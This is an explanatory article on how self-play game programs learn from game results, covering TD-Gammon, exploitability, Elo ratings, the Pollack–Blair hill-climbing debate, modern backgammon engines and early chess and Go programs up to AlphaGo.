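# Game results as the training signal for self-play programs, from TD-Gammon to AlphaZero

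## What does the result of a game prove?

In self-play, a game-playing program trains by playing against itself, or against its own earlier versions, and adjusting its play according to how the games end. It needs no teacher or expert games, because the rules determine who won. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, reached expert strength this way. Later programs used the same signal to reach expert or superhuman play in chess, Go, poker and Stratego (a board game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces).

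A *verifier* is a procedure that decides whether an outcome counts as success. Few verifiers are as exact as the rules of a board game or take as little computation to run. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with no knowledge beyond the rules. When a training game ends, the program applies the rules to the final position and records the result $z$ as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

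The result $z$ records only that one side won one game, but people usually want to conclude more. They may want to say that the winner's position was already winning ten moves earlier, which doesn't follow, because the loser may have had a good reply and missed it. Or they may want to say that nobody can beat the winner, which is even harder to establish because it is a claim about every possible opponent, including those that nobody has built yet.

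### A win that rewards a mistake

Even a very small game shows the gap. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the first player takes two, the second takes one, and the first takes the last counter. The result is correctly recorded as +1 for the first player.

Both players blundered, though. The first player's opening move left two counters, and the second player could have won immediately by taking both. The first player should have taken one counter, leaving three. The opponent would then have had to leave one or two, and the first player could have taken them all. After this game, a training procedure that strengthens every move the winner made will strengthen a losing move, even though the result is accurate.

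Calling the move "losing" takes some vocabulary. A *strategy* (or *policy*) is a complete rule for playing, one that gives a move, or a probability for each move, in every situation. The *value* of a position is the result, or the expected result where chance plays a part, if both sides play perfectly from there on. In the counter game anyone can find the values by working backwards from the end. A player facing one or two counters wins by taking everything. A player facing three must leave one or two, and so loses. A player facing four can leave three, and so wins. (Popular accounts often credit this backward reasoning to Ernst Zermelo's early work on chess. According to MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess*, Zermelo did no such thing, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first used the method in 1953.)

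*Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess* (Fraenkel, 1996) solves the game for a pile of any size. If players may take up to $t$ counters, the player to move loses exactly when the pile is a multiple of $t+1$, and otherwise wins by taking the remainder after division by $t+1$. With a limit of two, perfect play requires only division by three. A million divided by three leaves a remainder of one, so the winning move from a pile of a million is to take one counter.

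Chess programs have no such formula, so they use an *evaluation*, the program's own estimate of how a position will turn out. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) already included a way to score unfinished games. AlphaZero learns its evaluation $v$ from results. Training adjusts $v$ to reduce the squared error $(z-v)^2$, which is smallest on average when $v$ equals the mean result, so $v$ moves towards the average result of the program's own games from similar positions. Silver and colleagues describe $v$ as an estimate of the expected outcome. This differs from the position's value, which in chess is always exactly +1, 0 or −1 because the game has no dice or hidden cards. An evaluation of +0.2 therefore can't be a position's value; it is a forecast of how well fallible players will do from that position.

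The counter game is small enough to put the two quantities next to each other. Here the forecast assumes that both sides pick their moves by tossing a coin:

| Counters left | Value for the player to move | Average result if both sides move at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | +1 | +0.25 |

A player facing two counters has a certain win, and the average over random games puts the position at dead level.

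### Why nobody simply computes the value of a chess position

Fraenkel argued, in an article that grew out of a 2006 magazine note, that the enormous number of possible moves in chess does not explain its difficulty. Nim, in which players remove counters from several piles, has more possible moves than chess even at moderate size, yet it has a very easy winning strategy.

The better evidence comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Ordinary chess has only one size, so theorists generalise it to boards of $n \times n$ squares. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position of generalised chess is *EXPTIME-complete*. This means that the problem belongs to EXPTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in some power of $n$, and is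 as hard as any problem in that class. *Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine and Hearn, 2001) surveys such results and explains that each side in generalised chess has a single king, while the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow as a fractional power of $n$.

*A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) recounts how Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's proof translates a two-player game about logical formulas, already known to be EXPTIME-hard, into chess positions. A fast method for deciding chess positions would therefore also decide the logic game fast, and theorists have proved that no fast method for the logic game exists. Most hardness results in computer science rest on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, but Demaine and Hearn stress that EXPTIME-completeness gives a true lower bound, meaning that every algorithm needs exponential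 time in the worst case.

For Go, the answer depends on the *ko rule*, which stops players from capturing and recapturing the same stone forever. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that generalised Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules, which forbid the immediate recapture but allow longer cycles. Some other countries use a "superko" rule that bans any repeat of an earlier board position, and Robson's proof doesn't apply under that rule. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved a weaker result that still holds there, because their proof uses positions without kos. They showed that Go is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory.

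These theorems describe how the work grows as $n$ increases without limit, so they settle nothing about the 8×8 chessboard or the 19×19 Go board, where $n$ is fixed. A fixed board has finitely many positions, each with a value, and a large enough table would list them all. In the theorist's sense, then, perfect play on that board takes constant time, however large the constant. Generalised checkers is also EXPTIME-complete, yet Jonathan Schaeffer's team has computed that ordinary 8×8 checkers is a draw from the opening position.

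The theorems also concern arbitrary positions, and Fraenkel points out that the hard ones are midgames and endgames "carefully concocted" for the proof. The opening position is simple and symmetrical and may be easier to decide, as it is in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Deciding an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, but John Nash found a short argument that the first player wins from an empty board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second, since an extra stone in Hex never does any harm. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Nash's argument doesn't show how to play the opening.

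The calculation can't be done on real boards because the games are too large. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) estimates that Go has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points, far too many to store in a table. The theorems are only circumstantial evidence, but they make it unlikely that everyone has overlooked an easy rule for chess, something like dividing by three. Most experts believe, from experience of play, that perfect chess ends in a draw.

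### What many games can average out

A program that can't compute values can still play a very large number of games and average the results. If both sides move at random in the four-counter game, opening with one counter wins three games in four, and opening with two wins one in two. Any single game may reward the wrong move, as the example did, but the better opening is clear over a thousand games. With results of +1 and −1, the typical chance error in an average of $n$ games is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for a hundred games and 0.01 for ten thousand.

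More games do nothing about who the opponent was. Suppose the opponent always takes one counter. Opening with two now wins every time, while a player who opens with one and then moves at random wins only half the games. After a million games the record firmly prefers the losing move, and there is no noise left to blame. More generally, let $q$ be the probability that the opponent takes one counter when it has a choice. Opening with two wins with probability $q$. Opening with one, followed by random play, wins with probability $1-q/2$. The average therefore favours the mistake whenever $q$ is above two thirds. (The player's own later moves share the blame. Somebody who follows up correctly wins every game after opening with one, whatever $q$ is.)

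Self-play partly remedies this because the opponent is learning too. With two counters left, taking both always wins and taking one always loses, so a few games are enough to favor taking both. Once the program has learned to do that, opening with two loses every game, and the results start to count against that opening. In this way, the program learns sound play from the end of the game back towards the beginning. This depends on the program finding the reply that punishes a mistake when it plays the opponent's side. It is almost certain to find it with four counters, but in chess or Go the reply may lie in a line that the program's own games almost never enter, in which case the results won't distinguish the mistake from a good move.

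Fraenkel describes a game in which the second player always has a winning reply, but it is almost impossible to find. The first player names a composite number $x_1$. The players then take turns naming three more positive integers, with the second player choosing $x_2$ and $x_4$ and the first player choosing $x_3$. The second player wins if $(x_2+1)(x_4+1)=x_1$. Every composite number is the product of two factors greater than 1, so the second player wins with perfect play. But if the first player chooses the product of two huge primes, finding the factors means breaking the RSA encryption system. In a tournament, the first player would win game after game from a lost position, and more games would only strengthen the false impression that the first player has the advantage under perfect play.

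### What it would take to say that nobody can beat a player

This claim concerns the worst opponent a player could meet. The *best response* to a fixed strategy is the strategy that scores most against it. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy has a very useful property: on average it secures at least the value of the game against anybody. For any other strategy one can ask how far short of that guarantee it falls. Timbers and colleagues write the shortfall for player $i$ as

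$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$$

where $\pi_i$ is the player's strategy, $b(\pi_i)$ is the best response to it, $v_i^*$ is the value of the game for player $i$, and $v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$ is the average result when the strategy meets its best response. *Exploitability* is this shortfall averaged over the two seats, $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define the same quantity from the other side of the table, as how much a best response wins above the value of the game. An exploitability of zero is the precise form of "nobody can beat this player": no opponent can do better, on average, than the value of the game allows.

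Rock-paper-scissors shows why a match record is a poor substitute for exploitability. The value of the game is 0, and the equilibrium is to throw each shape a third of the time. Every strategy breaks even in the long run against an equilibrium player, including a program that throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who always throws paper, that program loses half its games, wins a quarter and ties the rest, for an average of −0.25. Its exploitability is 0.25, but no number of games against an equilibrium player would reveal it.

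AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. This is strong evidence of how AlphaZero does against Stockfish, although a program with a true loss rate of 3 percent would still go 100 games without a loss about one time in twenty, if the games are independent. The result is much weaker evidence of how AlphaZero would do against an opponent designed specifically to look for its mistakes.

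Exploitability cannot simply replace match results, for two reasons. Calculating it exactly requires going through the whole game tree, which is infeasible for Go or full-scale poker. It can also be a very blunt measure. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the strong program obviously plays better. They suggest also measuring how hard the winning line is to find, for instance by how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

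### Ratings

In practice most reports of a program's strength rely on an average over opponents, usually in the form of an *Elo rating*. This is a single number for each player, fitted so that differences between ratings predict win rates. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the formula. If players $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ wins is

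$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win about 76 percent of their games, and a player rated 400 points above is expected to win about 91 percent. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls by a constant (commonly 16 or 32) times the difference between the actual and predicted results. With a constant of 32, a player gains 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent. A player gains about 8 points for beating someone rated 200 points lower, and drops about 24 for losing to them.

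The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding a thousand points to every player's rating changes no prediction, so a rating alone doesn't show how far a player is from perfect play. The differences also depend on who was playing. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings stop moving exactly when each player's total of predicted wins against the pool of opponents equals its total of actual wins. An opponent that appears many times therefore counts many times, and they note that filling the pool with copies of a player that a program beats can inflate the program's rating. A single number also can't represent a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, which predicts an even contest between paper and rock even though paper always wins.

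Human chess ratings at least come from a large and varied pool of players. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that once self-play has made a program far stronger than humans, its only informative opponents are other programs. In practice, these are often earlier versions or close relatives of the program being tested.

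## How did a backgammon program learn from wins and losses alone?

Programs that learn from their own games are nearly as old as game-playing programs. In 1961 Donald Michie built MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes that learned noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). According to the web article *MENACE* (2015), it had 304 boxes, one for each position it could face. The operator drew a coloured bead at random from the box for the current position, and the colour determined the move. After a win, the operator added beads of the colours drawn during the game, and after a loss, the operator removed beads, so moves that tended to win became more likely. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes a computer simulation of the same trial-and-error scheme.

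MENACE rewards every move in a won game, including the mistakes. It also needs a box for every position, which is infeasible for a game like backgammon that has more than $10^{20}$ positions.

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, avoided the storage problem by scoring positions with a formula. The formula added a term for piece advantage to a weighted sum of 16 other terms, which the program chose from 38 that Samuel had written. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move. A second copy, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game and copied Alpha's formula when Alpha won. After 28 games, the program was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player".

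The result of the game played only a small part in this. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had stored for its previous position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one, and changed its weights to shrink the difference. A formula that scored every position the same would show no difference, so Samuel kept the piece-advantage term fixed to tie the scores to the actual balance of pieces. He noted that with the sign of that term reversed, the program would only learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers. The program's goal therefore came from the programmer rather than from the rules. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel admitted that even non-masters had learned to steer a later version into positions that it played very badly.

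### Which moves deserve the credit?

A game of backgammon lasts 50 or 60 moves and produces one result. Working out how much each move contributed to that result is the *temporal credit assignment problem*. Samuel's program had run into this problem. It gave credit to positions that allowed a spectacular move, but the quieter moves that had made it possible deserved the credit.

Richard Sutton turned Samuel's technique into a general method in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). Suppose a program forecasts a 60 percent chance of winning, and one move later forecasts 40 percent. The second forecast is probably more accurate because it is made closer to the end of the game. *Temporal-difference learning* (TD learning) therefore moves the first forecast towards the second without waiting for the result. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next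 forecast. This closes Samuel's loophole, because a program that gives every position the same score is now wrong at the end of nearly every game.

The version called TD($\lambda$) also passes each correction back to earlier positions, with a weight that shrinks at every step. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for a program whose forecasts depend on a set of adjustable weights $w$:

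$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the forecast at step $t$, and the program treats the difference between successive forecasts, $Y_{t+1}-Y_t$, as the error. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the forecast for position $k$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for earlier positions. After the last position $f$, the error is $z-Y_f$, where $z$ is the result of the game.

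The rule is easiest to follow with a program that keeps its forecasts in a table, one entry per position, since each gradient then just picks out that position's own entry. Take a game with three positions, which the program forecast at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 before going on to win ($z=1$). The errors are $+0.1$, $-0.2$ and $+0.6$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the first entry changes by

$$0.1\times(0.1-0.5\times0.2+0.25\times0.6)=0.015.$$

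The second changes by $0.1\times(-0.2+0.5\times0.6)=0.010$, and the third by $0.1\times0.6=0.060$. Other values of $\lambda$ share out the same win differently:

| Position | Forecast | Error at the next step | Change, $\lambda=0$ | Change, $\lambda=0.5$ | Change, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.010 | +0.015 | +0.050 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.020 | +0.010 | +0.040 |
| 3 | 0.4 | +0.6 | +0.060 | +0.060 | +0.060 |

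With $\lambda=1$ the errors add up to the gap between each forecast and the final result, so the program averages results, as AlphaZero does. With $\lambda=0$ the forecast for the second position goes down even though the program won, because the program rated the third position lower. The effect of a win then takes many games to reach the early positions, moving back one step at a time. Training with $\lambda=1$ is noisier, because all the luck in the rest of the game affects the update to every forecast. A low $\lambda$ reduces the noise but relies on later forecasts, which may be wrong.

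### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, chose backgammon to test whether this method could handle a hard problem. Two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track, and the first to take all of them off the end wins. Players can also form blockades, or land on ("hit") a lone enemy checker, called a *blot*, and send it back to the start. A win counts double, as a *gammon*, if the loser has not taken off any checkers. There are 21 different dice rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, so looking ahead even one turn means considering several hundred continuations, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Backgammon programs of the time therefore depended on judging positions well, and programmers tried to get that judgement from human experts. Tesauro's own earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from a database of expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

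TD-Gammon is a neural network that takes in a description of the board, passes it through a layer of intermediate ("hidden") units and outputs four numbers. These estimate the chances that White wins normally, White wins a gammon, Black wins normally or Black wins a gammon. To choose a move, the program scores the position that each legal move would produce and picks the move with the best score for the side to play. It plays both sides this way, and the TD($\lambda$) rule adjusts the network's weights during the game.

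The weights started out random, so the program at first played randomly, and its early games often ran to several hundred or even several thousand moves. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro calls the set-up "admittedly naive", and he did not expect it to produce anything useful. In those runs $\lambda$ was 0.7, so the error at the end of a game reached a position ten steps earlier at about 3 percent of full strength ($0.7^{10}\approx0.028$) and had almost no direct effect on the opening. The program had to learn its openings from its own forecasts of middle positions, which it had learned from its forecasts of endings.

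Training on game results alone worked. In the first few thousand games, the networks learned to hit opposing checkers, avoid leaving blots and build blocking points, and they picked up subtler ideas after some tens of thousands. The best network that saw only the raw board had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. It won 66.2 percent of its games against Gammontool, a typical commercial program that human experts beat about 75 percent of the time, and broke even with Neurogammon over 10,000 games. Tesauro also trained networks with the same inputs on more than 15,000 positions from human expert play. The best of those won only 59.4 percent of its games against Gammontool, and the self-taught network won 55 percent of its games against it.

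These figures slightly overstate how well the network played, because the self-taught networks were weak at racing and did not have to do it in the Gammontool tests. Once the two sides had passed each other and only a race remained, Gammontool's own routine played for both.

Tesauro suggests that programs trained to imitate experts did worse partly because they copied the experts' blocking style, which often led to complicated positions that the programs could not judge. A self-taught program may never find the expert strategies, but it practices on the positions that its own play produces. It gets little practice on other positions, which limits what it learns.

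### How much of the strength came from people?

The program that became famous started with some human knowledge, because Tesauro gave its network Neurogammon's hand-made features as extra inputs. According to Pollack and Blair, two critics of his conclusions, such features included the chance that an opponent will hit a blot and the chance of escaping from behind a blockade. With 80 hidden units and more than 300,000 training games, this network won 73 percent of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60 percent against Neurogammon. Every numbered version of TD-Gammon used the features. Training did not include the doubling cube, which lets a player offer to double the stakes in mid-game, so Tesauro added a doubling formula from the 1970s afterwards. From version 2.0 on, the program also looked one move further ahead before choosing.

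So self-play from the raw board matched the best previous product of expert data, and self-play together with human features went far beyond it. Tesauro reports three matches against some of the best players in the world:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Kit Woolsey, Joe Sylvester and other top players | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
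| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

These matches are too few to show that version 2.1 was better than 2.0, although the trend looks convincing. Over 40 games, the typical chance error is about 0.16 points per game even if every game is worth a single point, and gammons and doubled stakes make it larger. Wikipedia's article *TD-Gammon* reports that version 2.1 trained on about 1.5 million games, and that the world champion won a later 100-game series, in 1998, by only eight points.

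Stronger evidence came from studying individual moves by *rollout*. An analyst sets up the position after each candidate move and has a program play it out thousands of times with different dice. The move with the best average result counts as the best. For thirty years nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving one checker to an important point and risking a hit there. In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured splitting the two rearmost checkers instead. A few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 the slot had almost vanished from tournament play.

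Letting TD-Gammon judge its own ideas is circular, since a rollout averages games between two copies of an imperfect program. Tesauro grants the concern in theory but points out that rollouts by much weaker programs had already proved reliable for most ordinary positions. The tournament results, at least, did not depend on the program's own judgement. Woolsey, who checked dozens of TD-Gammon's games by rollout, concluded that its positional judgement was "far better than mine" and that humans kept an edge only in technical positions where they could calculate.

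### Why backgammon?

Tesauro had good reasons at the start to expect failure. Nobody had proved that TD($\lambda$) converges when it trains a multilayer network, let alone one that also picks the moves. Each change in the forecasts changes the play, which changes what the forecasts should be. He warned that such a program might get stuck in a "self-consistent but non-optimal" state, in which its forecasts fit its own games perfectly but it still plays badly.

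Gerald Tesauro, who created TD-Gammon, mainly credits the dice with keeping self-play from getting stuck in a narrow range of positions. In a game without chance, a program that always plays the move it rates highest can keep repeating nearly the same game, and early self-play experiments in checkers and Go did have this problem. In backgammon, the dice rolls lead to new positions even if the program always chooses moves the same way. Dice also help games end. Backgammon pieces move only forwards unless the opponent hits them, so even two random players eventually finish and produce a result to learn from. In a game without these properties, two random players might move their pieces back and forth for ever.

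The dice also make the value of a position easier for the network to learn. That value is an average over many possible futures, so a small change on the board usually changes it only a little. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a lost one.

It also helped that crude ideas about backgammon work well. Tesauro found that the networks first learned a *linear* evaluation, which adds a fixed amount for each feature of the board regardless of the others. It counts blots as bad and blocking points as good, for example. This alone plays better than a typical human beginner. The networks learned exceptions later, such as that holding the seventh point from home is valuable early on but a liability once all the other checkers have passed it. By then, the program was learning from games that were already somewhat sensible.

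Finally, the program could choose good moves without accurate forecasts. Its forecasts were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the best move was often only about a hundredth of a point better than the next. But the candidate moves on one turn lead to very similar positions, and the network misjudges similar positions by similar amounts. If the true values of two moves are 0.30 and 0.29 and the network puts them at 0.40 and 0.39, it still picks the right one. Doubling decisions depend on the forecast itself, not on a comparison between similar positions, so the errors don't cancel. Doubling errors were among the few faults that Robertie found.

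### Was it the algorithm or the game?

All of these explanations came after the fact. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair tested them by replacing the learning algorithm with *hill-climbing*. *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) describes a network with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights that all started at zero. At each step, the program added random noise to the current champion's weights to make a challenger, and the two played each other. If the challenger won clearly enough, the champion's weights moved 5 percent of the way towards the challenger's. The training method did not predict the result or divide credit among the moves.

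Luck was the main difficulty. If each game were a coin toss, a challenger no better than the champion would win at least three games out of four 31 percent of the time. Pollack and Blair reduced the effect of luck by having the two networks play each set of dice rolls twice, once from each side. They also raised the winning requirement as training went on, from three wins in four games to five in six and then seven in eight.

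After 100,000 generations, Pollack and Blair's champion network won 40 percent of its games against PUBEVAL, a benchmark program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best network they evolved won about 45 percent, which they believed was roughly the level of Tesauro's raw-board networks. An early version of their work, *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, called TD learning "non-essential" to TD-Gammon's success. Their 1998 paper softened this claim, saying that the algorithm gave "some advantage". They credited most of the success to self-play, which always supplies an opponent of the right strength, and to backgammon itself.

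Only one of ten further runs with the same settings produced a competitive player. In the other nine, the standard for challengers rose before they were winning often enough. When Pollack and Blair tied the increases to the challengers' success rate, all ten runs produced competitive players, though none quite as good as the original.

Pollack and Blair also compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent. Champion and challenger both played the same third network with the same dice, and the weights changed only if the champion lost every game and the challenger won every game. The program learned quickly against a weak fixed opponent, then slowed down because it was soon winning most games. It hardly learned at first against a strong one. Training with the champion as the opponent gave better results, averaged over four runs each, than training against any of the three fixed opponents,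 probably because a program learns most from games that either side might win. Backgammon games tend to stay open in this way. When Pollack and Blair played out positions from their program's games 200 times each, the chance of winning typically stayed between 15 and 85 percent as long as the two sides were still in contact, so an early blunder rarely made the rest of a game worthless for learning.

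They suggested that these swings also protect self-play from a kind of collusion. Two copies of a program can settle into play where neither exposes the other's faults, for example by always drawing or by taking turns throwing games. Backgammon has no draws, and a bad early move seldom gives the opponent an easy win.

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied to Pollack and Blair in the same issue of the journal. He ran his old networks against PUBEVAL under their conditions, and those with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units won 50.7, 55.7 and 60.2 percent of games. The 20-unit network is the fair comparison with hill-climbing because the architectures were almost the same, and it scored 11 to 16 percentage points higher. He estimated that this gap equals 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a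 world-class one. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, he got no higher than 41 percent. The weights were still very small when progress stopped, and a network with such small weights can compute little more than a linear function of its inputs. PUBEVAL is itself linear, so failing to match it suggested that hill-climbing had found only the simple ideas.

The reply refutes the claim that the two methods reached similar strength. Much of Pollack and Blair's argument still holds, because something about backgammon and self-play did let a very weak method go from zero to a respectable level. Tesauro's own observation that linear ideas play well explains how. TD learning accounts for the improvement beyond that level, but it is less clear whether only TD learning could have produced it. *GP-Gammon* (2005) evolved whole backgammon programs, and its best one won 58 percent of 1,000 games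 against PUBEVAL. The method didn't train a neural network, so the result doesn't show that hill-climbing on a network could have produced the same improvement.

### How strong backgammon programs are trained today

Other programmers, Boyan (1992) among the first, soon repeated Tesauro's result, but for decades the strongest programs with published methods used self-play only as a first stage. The best documented is GNU Backgammon, a free program. Johansen (2003), in *GNU Backgammon overview/background*, recalls that TD learning brought it only to an intermediate level, at an estimated rating of 1600. Its developers then looked for positions it misjudged, taking as the sign a large difference between its immediate score and its score after looking one move ahead. They rolled out each of these positions and trained the network on the averages. By early 2003 Johansen judged the program world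 class. In the later method, which Øystein (2020) described on the project's mailing list, developers collect positions where a quick choice of move and a deeper search disagree, roll them out, train the network on the results and repeat the process. The developer of wildbg, quoted by Murat K (2023) in *New backgammon engine*, dropped TD learning and trained on rollouts alone.

Rollouts still get their information from finished games, but they use thousands of games for one position where TD learning uses one. They are used mainly on positions the program is known to get wrong.

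At least four strong new programs appeared in 2026. Three of them, Open Sage, Raccoon and Whittington's Backgammon-NN, have documented training, and all three learned from GNU Backgammon's evaluations after their developers had tried self-play and seen it stall. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) shows that self-play doesn't have to stall there. PureTD uses no expert features and also learns to use the doubling cube by self-play. Its network has 563,000 weights, compared with about 25,000 in Tesauro's largest early network. Its learning rule is essentially TD($\lambda$) with $\lambda=0$, a setting Tesauro later preferred because it did as well as small positive values with about half the computation. Once progress levels off, training switches from using a single dice roll to averaging over all 21 possible rolls, which removes the luck of the next roll from each correction. Training takes about 250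 million games, or 70 hours on one workstation.

PureTD chooses moves without any look-ahead, yet it beats GNU Backgammon with one move of look-ahead by 0.027 points per game. Under the same conditions, it beats Open Sage by 0.024 points per game. GNU Backgammon beats PureTD only with two moves of look-ahead, which takes 70 to 100 times the computation per decision. PureTD scores 0.80 on the error scale of the commercial program eXtreme Gammon, where lower is better. The top human title requires a score of 2.5 or less, and only two living people hold it.

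Strehl also found that strength could stay flat for long stretches and then rise again. Another 500 million games added 0.003 to 0.007 points per game to models that had seemed to stop improving. Some of the earlier plateaus may therefore have appeared only because the developers stopped training too soon. Network size can't fully explain the plateaus, since Raccoon's self-play runs levelled off well below GNU Backgammon even though its network takes far more computation to run than PureTD's.

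About twice in a million games, PureTD and its opponent reach a complicated position that neither evaluates accurately. Both keep doubling, and the stakes get so high that Strehl had to cap each game at 128 points to get stable averages.

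## How did self-play come to master chess and Go?

Within a few years of TD-Gammon, several researchers tried the same method on chess and Go, with poor results. Neither game has dice to vary the play, and both are full of tactics that a network can hardly judge without looking several moves ahead. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver add in *KnightCap* that neural networks were too slow for this at the time, because each extra move of look-ahead multiplies the number of positions to evaluate. Most chess programs therefore used a simple weighted sum of features.

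### Chess and Go without dice

Thrun describes NeuroChess in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*. The program applied TD learning to a network that took 175 hand-designed board features as inputs. Each training game began with moves from a grandmaster game, and the program then finished it by playing itself. A separate network, which had learned from 120,000 expert games how positions usually develop, helped identify which features mattered. When both programs searched to the same shallow depth, NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games against GNU-Chess, a free program. When GNU-Chess searched twice as deep, NeuroChess won 11.

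NeuroChess played terrible openings, partly because TD learning reaches the opening last. The expert games also misled it. Grandmasters move the queen to the centre only when it is safe there, so in their games a central queen correlates with winning. NeuroChess learned that a central queen is good and brought its own out within three moves. More self-play fixed this, but it took much longer than learning from expert games because the program had to search for every move.

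Thrun also encountered a new form of Samuel's loophole. A network that scores every position as 0 makes an error only at the last of a chess game's many steps. To keep the network from learning to do this, Thrun made the learning rate for final results 20 times higher.

In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski first copied Tesauro's approach on a small 9×9 board in *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001). Their program replaced the randomness of dice by choosing its moves at random, favoring those it rated highly. It needed 659,000 games to narrowly surpass Wally, a weak public-domain program.

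They then trained a new network to predict who would hold each point on the board at the end of the game, as well as the overall result. This gave it more to learn from, because Go stones mostly stay where players put them, so the final board shows who won each part of it. The network also applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole board. With these changes, self-play surpassed Wally after 3,000 games, so most of the original slowness came from the network's design and from reducing each game to a single number.

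The same network learned faster still against a version of Wally that played some random moves. But after about 2,000 games, both the self-taught network and the one trained against Wally began to do worse against Many Faces of Go, a commercial program neither had faced in training. Schraudolph and colleagues concluded that each had started to fit the habits of its opponent.

KnightCap, a chess program by Baxter and colleagues, learned by playing people and programs on an internet chess server. It started with sensible values for the pieces and zero for every other feature. In 308 games over three days, its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, the level of a human master. A copy that learned from 600 games against itself scored only 11 percent against the version trained on the server. Baxter and colleagues suggest that stronger opponents steered KnightCap into positions it misjudged and would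 seldom have reached in self-play. Most people on the server also preferred opponents of similar strength, so KnightCap's opponents got stronger as it improved.

That test put self-play at a disadvantage, because KnightCap's copy played only 600 games, while TD-Gammon had needed hundreds of thousands. Self-play did later produce a strong chess program, Meep. According to Silver and colleagues, it started from random weights and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games, though it still depended on hand-designed features and a conventional chess search.

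KnightCap routinely lost to faster programs that searched deeper. Baxter and colleagues doubted that a better evaluation alone could fix this, and thought that learning which moves to search might bring much larger gains.

### AlphaGo's mixed recipe

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a world champion at Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues summarise how it worked in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A *policy network*, which gives a probability for each move, first learned to predict the moves of human experts. It then improved through self-play, by a method that made the moves of won games more likely and those of lost games less likely, much as MENACE did with beads. A second network, the *value network*, learned to predict who would win when the policy network played itself.

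During a match, AlphaGo combined the policy and value networks in a *tree search*, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. The policy network selected moves to examine. The value network, together with quick simulated games played to the end, evaluated the resulting positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

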